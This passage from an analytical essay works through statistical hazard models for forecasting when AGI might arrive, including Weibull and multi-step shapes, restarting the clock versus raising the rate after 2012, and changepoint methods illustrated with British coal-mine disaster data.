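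The long-run rate has the opposite effect, changing the chance by 2100 much more than the chance by 2040. If the falling profile settled at 1% a year instead of 1.5%, the chance by 2040 would fall from 37% to 35%, while the chance by 2100 would fall to 64%. At 2% a year the two figures would be 39% and 82%. Even with good evidence about the next six years, a forecaster's estimate for 2100 can depend mostly on a guess about the rate after that.

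### What the same forecasters should say in 2033

If 2032 ends without AGI, someone who still holds one of these profiles should calculate the chances from the start of 2033, using only the remaining hazard.

| Profile | Next ten years, judged in 2027 | Next ten years, judged in 2033 | Next ten years, judged in 2040 | Median year, judged in 2033 | By 2100, judged in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
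| Falling | 34% | 14% | 14% | 2079 | 63% |
| Constant | 17% | 17% | 17% | 2070 | 71% |
| Rising | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2070 | 74% |

After six years without AGI, the forecaster with the falling profile moves the median from 2055 to 2079, a delay of 24 years. The new median follows from the 2027 forecast, which gave a 70% chance of six years without AGI and already included the drop to 1.5%. To an outsider, the change may still look like a loss of nerve or an excuse for a failed prediction.

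The forecaster with the rising profile assigns a higher probability to transformative AI arriving within the next ten years as time passes without it. This is also consistent, because the ten-year window now extends past the end of 2039, when the rate rises. This forecaster's ten-year probability was the lowest of the three in 2027 and is the highest in 2040.

These forecasters never learn anything about the rate, because each is certain of a profile. Someone who is unsure which profile is right also has to revise the weights on them, for the same reason that the predictive hazard falls under Laplace's rule. If they start with a third on each, then after six years without AGI they should have 27% on the falling profile, 35% on the constant one and 38% on the rising one. The chance of AGI within ten years falls from 19% in 2027 to 13% in 2033. The weights change little because six years without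 AGI are fairly likely under every profile, and only 1.4 times as likely under the rising profile as under the falling one.

The date of the change can also be uncertain. Suppose a forecaster expects the hazard to fall from 6% to 1.5%, thinks it equally likely to do so at the end of 2029, 2032 or 2035, and cannot observe the fall when it happens. The forecaster's hazard then falls in stages, even though the actual rate may drop all at once. It is 6% at first, about 4.5% at the start of 2030, 2.9% at the start of 2033 and 1.5% from 2036. The chance of arrival within ten years falls from 34% in 2027 to 17% in 2033, a gentler drop than with a known date.

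### Weibull and lognormal hazards

For many purposes, it matters little whether the hazard is a step function or a smooth curve, though a smooth curve may seem more believable because few people would expect the odds of AGI to drop by three-quarters overnight at the end of 2032. In *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model*, Rodríguez replaces a smoothly falling hazard with a step function that has only three change points. The steps only roughly follow the hazard, yet the two survival curves are indistinguishable on his graph.

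The smooth curve he uses is a Weibull distribution, a standard choice in engineering. Its survival probability is

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k)

where b sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls steadily if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises steadily if k is above 1. In *Survival Models*, the example of a rising hazard is human mortality in old age. The example of a falling one is an insurance claim for an injury, which becomes less likely the longer the injured person has gone without making it.

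A race can produce a Weibull distribution. According to Minitab's *Weibull distribution in reliability analysis*, the distribution can describe a product with many identical and independent processes that lead to failure, where the product fails when the first process reaches a critical stage. The counterpart for AGI would be many research groups on separate routes, with arrival when the fastest group finishes. If each group's odds improve as its work accumulates, the hazard rises. The comparison is loose, because AI researchers copy one another's methods and all depend on the same supply of computer chips. A falling hazard is more naturally explained by the forecaster's ignorance of the rate, or by groups trying the most promising routes first.

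A waiting time has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows a bell curve. JMP, a maker of statistical software, explains that people often think of such a quantity as the product of many small random factors, and that engineers use the distribution for failure times that span several powers of ten. It could suit a research project whose length depends on how much work remains, how many people do it, how productive they are and how often they must start again, if each factor is uncertain by some multiple. The lognormal hazard starts near zero, climbs to a peak and then declines.

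The next table compares these shapes, along with a model of three steps that researchers must complete in order. Every row starts in 2027 and gives a 74.5% chance of transformative AI by 2100. One Weibull curve also matches the falling profile's 37% chance by 2040, and the other matches the rising profile's 6%. The lognormal has a median wait of 38 years, with a 68% chance that the wait is between 14 and 103 years.

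| Shape | Hazard at the start of 2028 | 2040 | 2100 | Next ten years, judged in 2027 | Next ten years, judged in 2033 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 0.62 | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 33% | 22% | 2051 |
| Weibull, k = 1.77 | 0.12% | 0.88% | 3.3% | 4% | 7% | 2076 |
| Lognormal | 0.05% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 9% | 17% | 2064 |
| Three steps in order | 0.01% | 0.66% | 3.2% | 2% | 5% | 2077 |

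In a forecast made in 2027, the falling Weibull and the falling step profile give almost the same probabilities of AGI arriving before 2030, in the 2030s and in the rest of the century. If AGI has not arrived by 2033, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is 22% under the Weibull and 14% under the steps. The smooth hazard is still falling in 2033, while the stepped one has already reached its floor. How the hazard falls therefore matters most to someone who has to forecast again after the fall.

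The Weibull curve also depends on when its clock starts. With k = 2, the hazard is proportional to the time elapsed. If the clock starts in 2027, the hazard climbs from zero to 3.7% by 2100. If it starts in 1956, and the chance of AGI by 2100 is still 74.5% given none by 2027, the hazard is already 1.2% in 2027 and only doubles, to 2.5%, by 2100. Starting the clock in 2027 treats the previous 71 years of work as if they had contributed nothing. A falling Weibull that starts in 2027 has an infinite hazard at the first instant. This does no harm to the forecast over a decade, but it makes the hazard for the first few days unreliable.

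Davidson rejects some smooth shapes because of how they behave in the far future. Under a normal distribution over dates, the forecaster grows ever more confident that the next year will bring success, which he thinks absurd after, say, 500 years of failure. A rising Weibull has the same defect. A constant known rate has a milder one, because even 10,000 years of failure would not lower it. He would use a uniform distribution, in which every year up to some end date is equally likely, only if there were good reason to expect AGI by that date. If AGI were certain to arrive before 2100, a uniform distribution would give a hazard of 1.4% in 2027 and 10% in 2090, and the hazard would grow without limit as the end date approached.

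These objections concern centuries of failure and have little force before 2100. A hazard that rises to 3.3% by the end of the century is not absurd, and silly answers for the year 2500 are a poor reason to reject the rising Weibull. Davidson's argument is stronger against a lognormal over computing power or researchers' work. If those inputs grow by a constant percentage each year, their logarithm grows linearly, and a lognormal over inputs becomes a normal distribution over dates. The hazard then keeps rising forever, and this problem appears sooner than the name "lognormal" suggests. Davidson would accept such a distribution only with an independent reason to expect AGI by the time the inputs reach some level.

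### Several steps that must all be completed

A hazard can also start near zero because success needs more than one thing to happen. Suppose AGI requires three advances in a fixed order, and researchers complete each one at a known rate r once they have completed the one before. The survival probability is

S(t) = e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2)

The three terms in the bracket correspond to having completed none, one or two of the steps. AGI can arrive only when a single step remains, so the hazard is r times the probability that researchers have reached the last step, given that they have not finished it. In the table above, r is 5.3% a year. At the start of 2040 the probability of being on the last step is 12%, which gives a hazard of 0.66%. By 2100 the probability is 61% and the hazard is 3.2%. If AGI never arrived, the hazard would keep rising towards 5.3% as the forecaster became nearly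 sure that only one step was left.

If researchers can work on all three advances at the same time, the early hazard is higher but still small. At the same rates, the chance of AGI before 2030 is 0.3%, compared with 0.06% if the advances must come one after another.

The forecast here also depends heavily on how many steps remain. Someone in 2040 who knows only that AGI has not arrived gives it a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance is 41% if they also know that two steps are complete, and 2% if they know that none are.

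In Davidson's model with several achievements, each with its own unknown rate, researchers can complete them in any order. He also simulated a sequential version, which he could not solve with a formula, where they can complete at most one step a year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI in this version stays below that in his simple one-step model for about 50 years and then overtakes it. After 50 years of effort, the two chances are within a factor of about two of each other. The any-order model reaches the same level of agreement with the one-step model after about 35 years.

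As before, Davidson sets both models to give the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years. Because the sequential model gives very little chance to the early decades, its yearly chance later ends up somewhat higher than the simple model's. The two models also agree because the forecaster still does not know how many steps remain.

Davidson's clock starts in 1956, so by 2027 it has run for 71 years, well past the point at which the models converge. The three-step row in the table starts from zero in 2027, which assumes that researchers have so far completed none of the steps. Few people who work on AI would accept that. A forecaster who wants a hazard near zero in the late 2020s because AGI "needs several breakthroughs" has to claim that more than one of them is still missing.

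The agreement depends on the 100-year condition. If the two models instead share a low chance of AGI within the first 500 years, the sequential delay lasts much longer. Davidson describes how to get a very low forecast this way, by assuming 100 separate achievements and a first-trial probability of 1/1000. He gives this scenario some weight but thinks it unreasonable to be confident in it, since it implies that a century of effort had almost no chance of success. He also treats the steps as independent, so quick progress on one doesn't change the forecast for the others, and admits that this is fairly unrealistic. If the steps tend to be easy or hard together, a run of quick successes should raise the forecast for those that remain.

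A factor of two also matters over a long period. Halving a constant hazard of 2% a year lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 77% to 52%. Davidson's result is a good reason not to worry much about a simple model's unrealistic first years when forecasting the next decade or two. But it leaves considerable room for disagreement about the rest of the century, even among people who agree about everything except the number of steps.

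## Modelling the deep learning era: restarting the clock or raising the rate

The best-known candidate date for a jump in the hazard of AGI is 2012. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning began to take over the field. Dating the change to the start of 2012 splits the record through the end of 2026 into 56 years under the old conditions and 15 under the new ones.

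People who call the years since 2012 a new regime may mean that the earlier failures are no evidence about today's rate. A forecaster who takes this view restarts the clock, dropping the 56 old years and estimating the rate from the other 15. Or they may mean that the rate is now the old rate times a rate multiplier, k. The forecaster then keeps all 71 years of failure, because a very low rate before 2012 would still imply a fairly low one now. Both views raise the forecast, so people easily confuse them, but the increases can differ greatly.

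### Restarting the clock

Under the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, the survival probability is T/(T + t), where T is the length of the record and t is the number of years ahead. At the start of 2027, T is 71 if the clock started in 1956 and 15 if it restarted in 2012. The restart raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 13/84, or 15%, to 13/28, or 46%, and the chance by 2100 from 51% to 83%. It raises the predictive hazard at the start of 2027 from 1.4% to 6.7% per year.

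A forecaster who starts from a first-trial probability of 1/100, with one virtual success, gets a much smaller increase. After n years of failure, this forecaster gives AGI a chance of m/(99 + n + m) in the next m years. If the clock starts in 1956, the chance by 2040 is 13/183, or 7.1%. Restarting it in 2012 raises that to 13/127, or 10.2%, and raises the chance by 2100 from 30% to 39%.

A first-trial probability of 1/100 has the same effect in the formula as 99 extra years of failure. When both forecasters drop the same 56 years, the effective record therefore shrinks by only a third with this first-trial probability, from 170 years to 114, but by most of its length under the time-invariant rule, from 71 years to 15.

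Restarting the clock can raise an estimate only back to its starting value. By the start of 2012, 56 years without AGI had lowered the estimate of the forecaster who began at 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 156, and a restart returns it to 1 in 100. Someone using Laplace's rule with yearly trials began at 1 in 2 and had come down to 1 in 58, so a restart returns that estimate to 1 in 2.

Davidson finds the same pattern when he restarts the clock by moving his start date to 2000. The table gives his 2020 estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036.

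| First-trial probability | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, his best single figure, removing 44 years of failure raises the chance by about half a percentage point. For first-trial probabilities of 1/50 or lower, moving the start from 1956 back to 1945, when engineers built the first digital computers, lowers the chance by at most one percentage point. The late start matters mainly to people who were already optimistic. His overall estimates reflect this, with a start in 2000 getting 15% of the weight in the central estimate and 80% in the high one.

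Restarting the clock in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives exactly the same forecast as starting it in 1956 at 1/44 and counting the 56 failures before 2012. Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify for a clock that starts in 1956, so by his standard the restart matches a forecast that began slightly too optimistic. The restart may still be right, but it needs an argument that the early years were uninformative.

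Restarting the clock also discards evidence that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster starts with a 20% weight on impossibility and otherwise uses a first-year probability of 1/100, the 71 years without AGI since 1956 raise that weight to 30%. With a restart in 2012, it rises to only 22%.

The time-invariant rule is weakest just after a restart, when the record is short, which is the situation Sevilla and Erdil warn about. Restarting the clock brings back the rule's high initial odds and discards the failures that had corrected them. The 46% by 2040 is therefore a poor estimate to adopt merely because deep learning opened a new period. Most of the increase comes from the high odds the rule assigns at the start of any period.

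### Raising the rate

A forecaster who thinks deep learning made AGI easier to reach can raise the hazard rate from λ per year before 2012 to kλ per year afterwards. The prior is the same as before, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. In continuous time, this corresponds to a density of 99e^(−99λ) for λ.

For a given λ, the probability of no AGI in the 56 years to the end of 2011 is e^(−56λ), and the probability of none in the next 15 is e^(−15kλ). Averaging their product over the belief about λ gives

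P(no AGI before 2027) = ∫₀^∞ 99e^(−99λ) · e^(−56λ) · e^(−15kλ) dλ = 99/(155 + 15k)

The period from 2012 to the start of 2040 is 28 years long, so the same calculation gives

P(no AGI before 2040) = 99/(155 + 28k)

Dividing the later probability by the earlier one gives the survival probability from 2027 to 2040, and subtracting that from 1 gives

P(AGI by 2040, given none before 2027) = 13k/(155 + 28k)

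For 2100, 73 replaces 13 and 88 replaces 28.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives 13/(13 + 15 + 155/k), which is the time-invariant rule with a record of 15 + 155/k years. The 15 years since 2012 count in full. Each of the 56 years before 2012, and of the 99 that represent the forecaster's initial doubts, counts as only 1/k of a year because the old rate was 1/k of the current one. The next table gives the results for this prior and for a more sceptical one whose first-trial probability is 1/300.

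| Rate multiplier k | Effective record at 1/100 | 1/100: by 2040 | 1/100: by 2100 | 1/300: by 2040 | 1/300: by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no jump) | 170 years | 7% | 30% | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 92.5 years | 12% | 44% | 6% | 27% |
| 5 | 46 years | 22% | 61% | 13% | 46% |
| 10 | 30.5 years | 30% | 71% | 20% | 59% |
| 100 | 16.6 years | 44% | 82% | 41% | 80% |
| Without limit | 15 years | 46% | 83% | 46% | 83% |

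The effective record is also the median wait, so with k = 10 the forecaster gives even odds of AGI within about 30 years.

Multiplying the rate by ten raises the forecast by less than a factor of ten, even over short periods. If the rate rose tenfold in 2012, the 15 years since then without AGI count as 150 years at the old rate. This lowers the estimate of the old rate from 1 in 170 a year to about 1 in 305. Ten times the lower estimate gives a hazard of 3.3% for 2027, which is 5.6 times the 0.59% estimated without a jump.

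This also limits the probability of AGI by 2040 to 46% under the 1/100 prior, however large k is. A 25% chance requires k to be about 6.5, and a 40% chance requires about 34. A forecaster with this kind of prior needs a later change date, or evidence about how close current AI systems are to AGI, to justify a probability above 50%.

The ceiling is the forecast that the time-invariant rule gives after a restart in 2012. As k grows, the weight of the earlier years and the initial doubts falls towards zero, leaving only the 15 years since 2012. So a forecaster who restarts the clock with that rule gets nearly the same numbers as someone who believes the rate rose a hundredfold, perhaps without meaning to claim such a rise.

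A restart with a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives only 10%, while an unlimited multiplier gives 46%, even though both give the old years no weight as evidence. The results differ because the 1/100 in the restart is the probability for the first year after the change date. With a multiplier, it is the probability for 1956, and the estimate for years after the change date is k times higher. A restart at 1/100 is equivalent to a multiplier of 155/99, or about 1.6.

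The forecaster therefore has to decide which period of AI research the first-trial probability applies to. Davidson based his mainly on scientific fields that set out to build something ambitious. If those fields had most of the tools they needed when they began, they are comparable to AI from the moment it had its tools, and restarting the clock is the natural model. If they also spent decades waiting for instruments or materials, they are comparable to AI from 1956, and a jump in the hazard rate would call for a multiplier. His list contains only 11 successes, so it is hard to settle the question from it.

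Davidson counts the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 as between 139 and 220 modern years. Though he does not call this a rate multiplier, it in effect sets the yearly rate after 1956 at 32 to 50 times the earlier average. Few people would object, since nobody in the Bronze Age could have built a computer. The dispute is over whether a comparable increase happened within the history of AI itself.

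### The argument for a jump

The case for a higher rate since about 2012 has three parts. They support different models, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

One reason to restart the clock is hardware. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, nobody could have built it before such machines were affordable, however good their ideas, so earlier failures are not evidence that it is difficult. Davidson uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. The price of a machine that powerful fell to $1 billion in about 2000.

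This argument depends on brain-scale computing being necessary. A cleverer algorithm might need much less, in which case the early years were real attempts. Even with enough computing power to run a mind, developers may not know how to produce one, and training may take far more computation than running the finished system. Davidson uses a stricter test for a model that counts growth in computing power instead of years. He assumes that developers have to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to fix its faults, which takes about 10^21 operations. By his figures, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, so developers had passed this threshold too, but only recently.

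Before deep learning, researchers usually wrote separate systems for vision, translation and games. Now they train broadly similar networks for all three, and these tend to improve with greater size and more data. If AGI once required dozens of separate inventions and now requires mostly larger networks and more data, far fewer steps remain, and the earlier models with several steps show how much that can raise the hazard. This is another reason for a multiplier, but the old failures are still evidence of how hard the remaining steps might be.

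Its weak point is the word "mostly". If more computing power and data will supply the abilities that Hassabis listed as missing, such as dependable memory, the multiplier could be large. If each ability needs an idea as important as deep learning, the old rate of finding such ideas is still relevant. Sceptics who expect language models to stall often conclude that the hazard would then drop to its old level. Others reply that a stall would leave behind cheap computing, better software and many more trained researchers, all of which would speed up whatever came next. On that view, k would lose the part of its increase due to this method but keep the part due to hardware and people.

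Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. More money pays for more and larger attempts, so it should raise the yearly chance of success, but by how much is uncertain. Davidson points out that in many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially since about 1950 while the pace of innovation has not visibly increased. If AI research meets the same diminishing returns, a tenfold increase in spending would raise the rate by much less than tenfold.

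A step in the hazard rate in 2012 also fits growing investment poorly. Spending rose every year, so a hazard that tracked it would rise too. A single jump to a constant rate can approximate this over a decade, but it will overstate the hazard just after 2012 and understate it later, as long as spending rises faster than its returns diminish.

None of these three arguments determines the value of k. Someone who accepts only the hardware argument has a reason to restart the clock with an informative prior, which gives about 10% by 2040. Someone who accepts all three might think the rate rose severalfold, and a multiplier between 5 and 10 gives 22% to 30%. The difference comes mainly from a judgement about how much general methods and money have shortened the remaining work.

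### How much the change date matters

Deep learning emerged gradually, so its era could be dated from years other than 2012. Two candidates are 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Davidson's hardware threshold gives 2000, and keeping the original 1956 start assumes no change. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2040 and by 2100 for each date, taken at the start of the year.

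| Change date | Time-invariant rule, clock restarted | 1/100, clock restarted | 1/100, rate ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 (no change) | 15%, 51% | 7.1%, 30% | 7.1%, 30% |
| 2000 | 33%, 73% | 9.4%, 37% | 24%, 64% |
| 2012 | 46%, 83% | 10.2%, 39% | 30%, 71% |
| 2017 | 57%, 88% | 10.7%, 40% | 33%, 74% |
| 2022 | 72%, 94% | 11.1%, 41% | 38%, 77% |

If a forecaster restarts the clock with an informative prior, varying the start date of the deep learning era between 2000 and 2022 changes the probability of AGI by 2040 by less than two percentage points. The date matters more if the forecaster instead multiplies the hazard rate by ten, because each year without AGI since the jump is evidence against the high rate. A later jump leaves fewer such years and so gives a higher forecast.

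Under the time-invariant rule, the forecast depends mostly on the restart date. Moving it from 2012 to 2022 raises the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 46% to 72%, and a restart at the beginning of 2026 would give 93%. Two people who agree on the rule, the history of AI and the importance of deep learning can still differ by 26 percentage points if one restarts the clock at AlexNet and the other at ChatGPT.

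A date based on hardware prices depends on the assumed budget. By the figures Davidson uses, the price of computing fell by 11 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, or tenfold about every six years. At that average pace, the machine that cost $1 billion in 2000 would have cost $10 million around 2012 and $1 million around 2017. A government or a very large company might spend $1 billion on a single project, but the university groups that did much of the early work on deep learning had far less, so a threshold in the 2010s may fit them better. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by another six years.

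### The booms of the 1960s and 1980s

Advances before deep learning also persuaded people that AI had entered a new era. By the 1960s programs could prove theorems in logic and solve algebra problems, and some leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation. In the 1980s companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. Funding and interest fell after both booms. Enthusiasts in either period could have restarted the clock by citing a promising general method and rapidly growing investment, two of today's three arguments for doing so.

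The time-invariant rule applies to earlier forecasters exactly as it applies to a forecaster today. After a restart, the median wait always equals the time since the restart. Someone who restarted the clock in 1960 would have said in 1965 that AGI had even odds of arriving by 1970, and someone who restarted it in 1980 would have said in 1985 that it had even odds of arriving by 1990. Each would have given a 72% chance of arrival within 13 years, the same figure that the table gives for 2040 after a restart in 2022.

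Both forecasts would have failed. If such forecasts were well calibrated, two misses in a row would happen about 8% of the time. That is a bad sign, but two forecasts are a small sample. A more serious problem is that a forecaster who restarts the clock at every boom discards the long record of failure, including earlier booms that came to nothing, and that record was the reason for using the rule.

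One remedy is to treat each boom as a trial. After two failed booms, Laplace's rule gives the present one a 1 in 4 chance of producing AGI. The rule gives too high a chance here as well, since it would have given the boom of the 1960s even odds. If the first boom is instead given a 1 in 10 chance, with one virtual success, the present one has a 1 in 12 chance. With only two earlier booms, these estimates depend almost entirely on the starting guess, but this method does lower the current boom's chance to reflect the earlier failures.

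The objection has much less force against an informative restart. Starting from 1/100 in 1960 or 1980, the same enthusiasts would have given AGI an 11% chance within 13 years, so it is not surprising that AGI didn't arrive. The objection does apply to rate multipliers. A forecaster who had raised the rate tenfold in 1960, again in 1980 and again in 2012 would now put it at a thousand times its 1956 level and give AGI a 41% chance by 2040, close to the ceiling. Anyone who proposes a large k for deep learning should be able to explain why earlier methods did not justify one.

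Hardware prices offer a measurable way to distinguish the present from the earlier booms. At the average pace of price decline in Davidson's figures, a machine with 10^15 operations per second would have cost about a quadrillion dollars in 1965, far more than the world's annual output, and nearly $400 billion in 1985. An enthusiast who accepted the threshold could not have restarted the clock in either decade, however impressive the programs were. The boundary depends on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, neither of which changes with excitement about AI.

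This reply works only if there is a reason for the threshold other than the success that followed it. Brain-level computing power has one, because the brain is the only known system with general intelligence, so its computing power is a natural guess at what AGI needs. The dates 2012, 2017 and 2022 have no such support, because people chose them based on what the new systems turned out to do. That performance is a poor reason to discard the earlier record, since any boom looks like a fresh start to people living through it. It is still legitimate evidence that the rate has risen, and a forecaster can use it to argue for a multiplier.

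The hardware reply is therefore a better defence of a restart in 2000 than of one in 2012, and the earlier date gives lower forecasts. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, a restart in 2000 gives AGI a 9.4% chance by 2040. To raise that to 24%, a forecaster would have to claim that the rate rose tenfold in 2000, and affordable brain-scale computing alone does not establish so large a rise.

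## What seventy years without AGI can show about the hazard

Laplace's rule, clock restarts and rate multipliers all rely on the observation that AGI has not arrived. This is evidence against high hazards, but it cannot show when the hazard was high or low, so it cannot show whether the hazard jumped in 2012.

### The likelihood of a record with no events

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigned to what happened. In a medical study, a patient who died at time t contributes h(t) × S(t) to the likelihood, because the patient had to survive until t and then die. As *Maximum Likelihood with Censored Data* explains, a patient who is still alive when the study ends at time t contributes only S(t).

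AI research resembles a study of a single patient who is still alive after 71 years. For any hazard history from 1956 to the end of 2026, the likelihood is therefore

L = S(71) = exp(−H)

where H is the cumulative hazard over those years. The hazard in any one year affects L only through this total. If two histories have the same H, they assign the record the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The hazard after 2026 does not appear in the formula at all. The record can favour one future over another only if the forecaster assumes a link between the future and the past, such as the constant rate in Laplace's rule.

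If AGI did not exist at the end of 2026, it did not exist in 1980 or 2011 either. The earlier years therefore add no information, and the order of the 71 years of failure cannot reveal a trend in the hazard.

The table shows two invented histories with the same cumulative hazard.

| | Rising history | Falling history |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year, 1956–2011 | 0.25% | 0.85% |
| Hazard per year, 2012–2026 | 2.4% | 0.16% |
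| Cumulative hazard to the end of 2026 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of no AGI before 2027 | 61% | 61% |
| AGI by 2040, if the latest rate continues | 27% | 2% |
| AGI by 2100, if the latest rate continues | 83% | 11% |

Someone who thinks deep learning made AGI much easier to reach would favour the rising history, while a sceptic might favour the falling one, on the view that deep learning drew researchers away from the approaches that would have worked. Anyone who considered the two histories equally likely in 1956 should still consider them equally likely in 2027.

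The record limits how large H can plausibly be. A cumulative hazard of 3 would have left only a 5% chance of no AGI by now, so an average hazard above about 4.2% a year since 1956 is hard to believe. But if nearly all the hazard came after 2011, the same limit allows 20% a year, which would give a 93% chance of AGI by 2040 if it continued. The record sets no lower limit, because a hazard of zero fits it best. Davidson finds the same asymmetry when he gives two first-trial probabilities equal weight in 1956. If they are 1/10 and 1/100, the failures up to 2020 reduce the weight on the higher one to 17%. If they are 1/1000 and 1/10,000, its weight falls only to 49%.

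A similar problem arises in research on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Toby Ord initially suggested that a constant hazard of failure per minute explained this. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves with shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the hazard measured across a mixture of tasks would also decline if each task had its own constant hazard. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running an agent on the same task many times.

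The forecast T/(T + t) has the same ambiguity, since it fits both a constant but unknown rate and a known rate that falls. Rerunning the history of AI research many times could distinguish the two, but nobody can do that.

### A change date that the data can reveal

It is possible to estimate when a hazard rate changed if there are many events. The standard example is a list of explosions in British coal mines that killed ten or more men. The yearly counts in *British Coal Mine Disasters* run from 1851 to 1962 and add up to 191. There were 127 disasters in the 41 years to the end of 1891, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the next 71 years, or 0.9 a year. That second period is exactly as long as the record of AI research, which contains no arrival of AGI.

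Lopes (2014), in *Gibbs sampler*, a set of lecture slides, works through the Bayesian method. It assumes that disasters happen at a rate λ₁ per year for the first m years and λ₂ afterwards. The number in each year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Before seeing the data, the analyst treats all 112 possible values of m as equally likely and spreads belief about each rate over a range of values. If s disasters happened in the first m years, the likelihood is proportional to

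e^(−mλ₁) × λ₁^s × e^(−(112−m)λ₂) × λ₂^(191−s)

The analyst then averages this over the possible rates to get one number for each m, and divides each number by their sum to get the probability of each change date. Lopes finds average rates of 3.12 and 0.92 a year and a change around 1890, with a 95% chance that it came between 1886 and 1895.

The two exponential factors multiply to exp(−H), the probability of a record with no events. The powers of λ₁ and λ₂ come from the disasters, and they let us estimate when the rate changed. With the best-fitting rates for each date, the data are over 200,000 times as probable if the rate changed at the end of 1891 as if it changed at the end of 1906.

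AGI has not arrived, so both powers equal 1 and the likelihood is just exp(−H). Suppose a forecaster applies the method to the 71 years since 1956, with separate rates before and after a change in the hazard and a first-trial probability of 1/100 for each rate. The probability that the change came after m years is then proportional to 1/((99 + m)(170 − m)). The most probable date is only 7% more probable than the least probable one. Dates near the two ends of the record are the most probable, because a single low rate can then explain almost all the years without AGI.

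An observer in the 1890s could have noticed the change in the mines quickly. Four disasters occurred from 1892 to 1895, which is 47 times as probable at a rate of 0.9 a year as at 3.1. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that calculates the probability of each possible time since the last change and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Evidence other than the counts also points to a change. Parliament passed a Coal Mines Regulations Act in 1887, and *Coal Mine Disaster Data* mentions a sharp fall in labour productivity at the end of the 1880s and the founding of a miners' union, the Miners' Federation, in 1889.

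Even 191 events were not enough to determine the shape of the hazard. *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010) found that two change points were more probable than one, and that a gradual decline was also defensible. Forecasters who debate whether the hazard of AGI jumped in 2012 or rose steadily are trying to make a finer distinction without any events.

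Events also reduce the influence of the prior. In Sevilla and Erdil's example of large earthquakes in Chile, the chance of another before 2030, based on the last three earthquakes, is 62% under their prior and 76% under Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Based on the 14 earthquakes since 1906, the chances are 56% and 60% (using yearly trials for Laplace's rule). Forecasters with different priors about the shape of AGI's hazard will not converge in this way while AGI has not arrived.

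### What the years since 2012 show about the rate multiplier

We can still use the record to test a rate multiplier, because a larger multiplier implies a larger cumulative hazard. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2012 thinks the rate has either stayed the same, risen fivefold or risen tenfold, and gives each possibility a probability of one third. The prior for the old rate has a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, as in the previous section. Given no AGI before 2012, the chance of none from 2012 to the end of 2026 is 155/(155 + 15k) for a rate multiplier of k.

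| Rate multiplier k | Weight in 2012 | Chance of no AGI, 2012–2026 | Weight in 2027 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.91 | 44% | 7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.67 | 32% | 22% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.51 | 24% | 30% |

To get the new weights, the forecaster multiplies each old weight by the chance in the third column and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The new weights lower the forecast, averaged over the three multipliers, from 20% to 17% for 2040 and from 54% to 50% for 2100.

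The change is small partly because the forecaster would have given 15 years without AGI a 70% chance in 2012. Also, a believer in a tenfold jump can explain the absence of AGI by lowering the estimate of the old rate instead of the multiplier. If AGI has still not arrived by the start of 2040, the weight on the tenfold jump falls only to 21%, and if it has not arrived by 2100, the weight is still 14%. Someone with a first-trial probability of 1/300 learns even less from the 15 years and lowers the forecast for 2040 from 12% to 11%.

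The record gives stronger evidence against extreme multipliers. With a hundredfold jump (k = 100), the chance of no AGI since 2012 would have been only 9%, so the odds favoring no jump over such a jump are now almost ten times what they were in 2012.

The forecaster has to update the weights, even though the change is small. Davidson shows why with a button that has a 50% chance of never making a sound and a 50% chance of making one on half of all presses. Someone who never updates these weights gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, and so gives three presses a 58% chance of at least one. But there is only a 50% chance that the button can make a sound at all. A forecaster who keeps equal weights on the three multipliers every year makes the same mistake.

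### Averaging over an unknown change date

The same method also works when the date of the change is uncertain. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) treats each possible year of change in the coal data as a separate model and averages the results, weighting each model by its probability. The next table does this for AGI with five hypotheses, which have equal weight before the record is taken into account. Four of them assume that the hazard rises tenfold at the start of a particular year.

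| Change date | Chance of no AGI, 1956–2026 | Weight in 2027 | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.58 | 29% | 7% |
| 2000 | 0.24 | 12% | 24% |
| 2012 | 0.32 | 16% | 30% |
| 2017 | 0.38 | 19% | 33% |
| 2022 | 0.46 | 23% | 38% |

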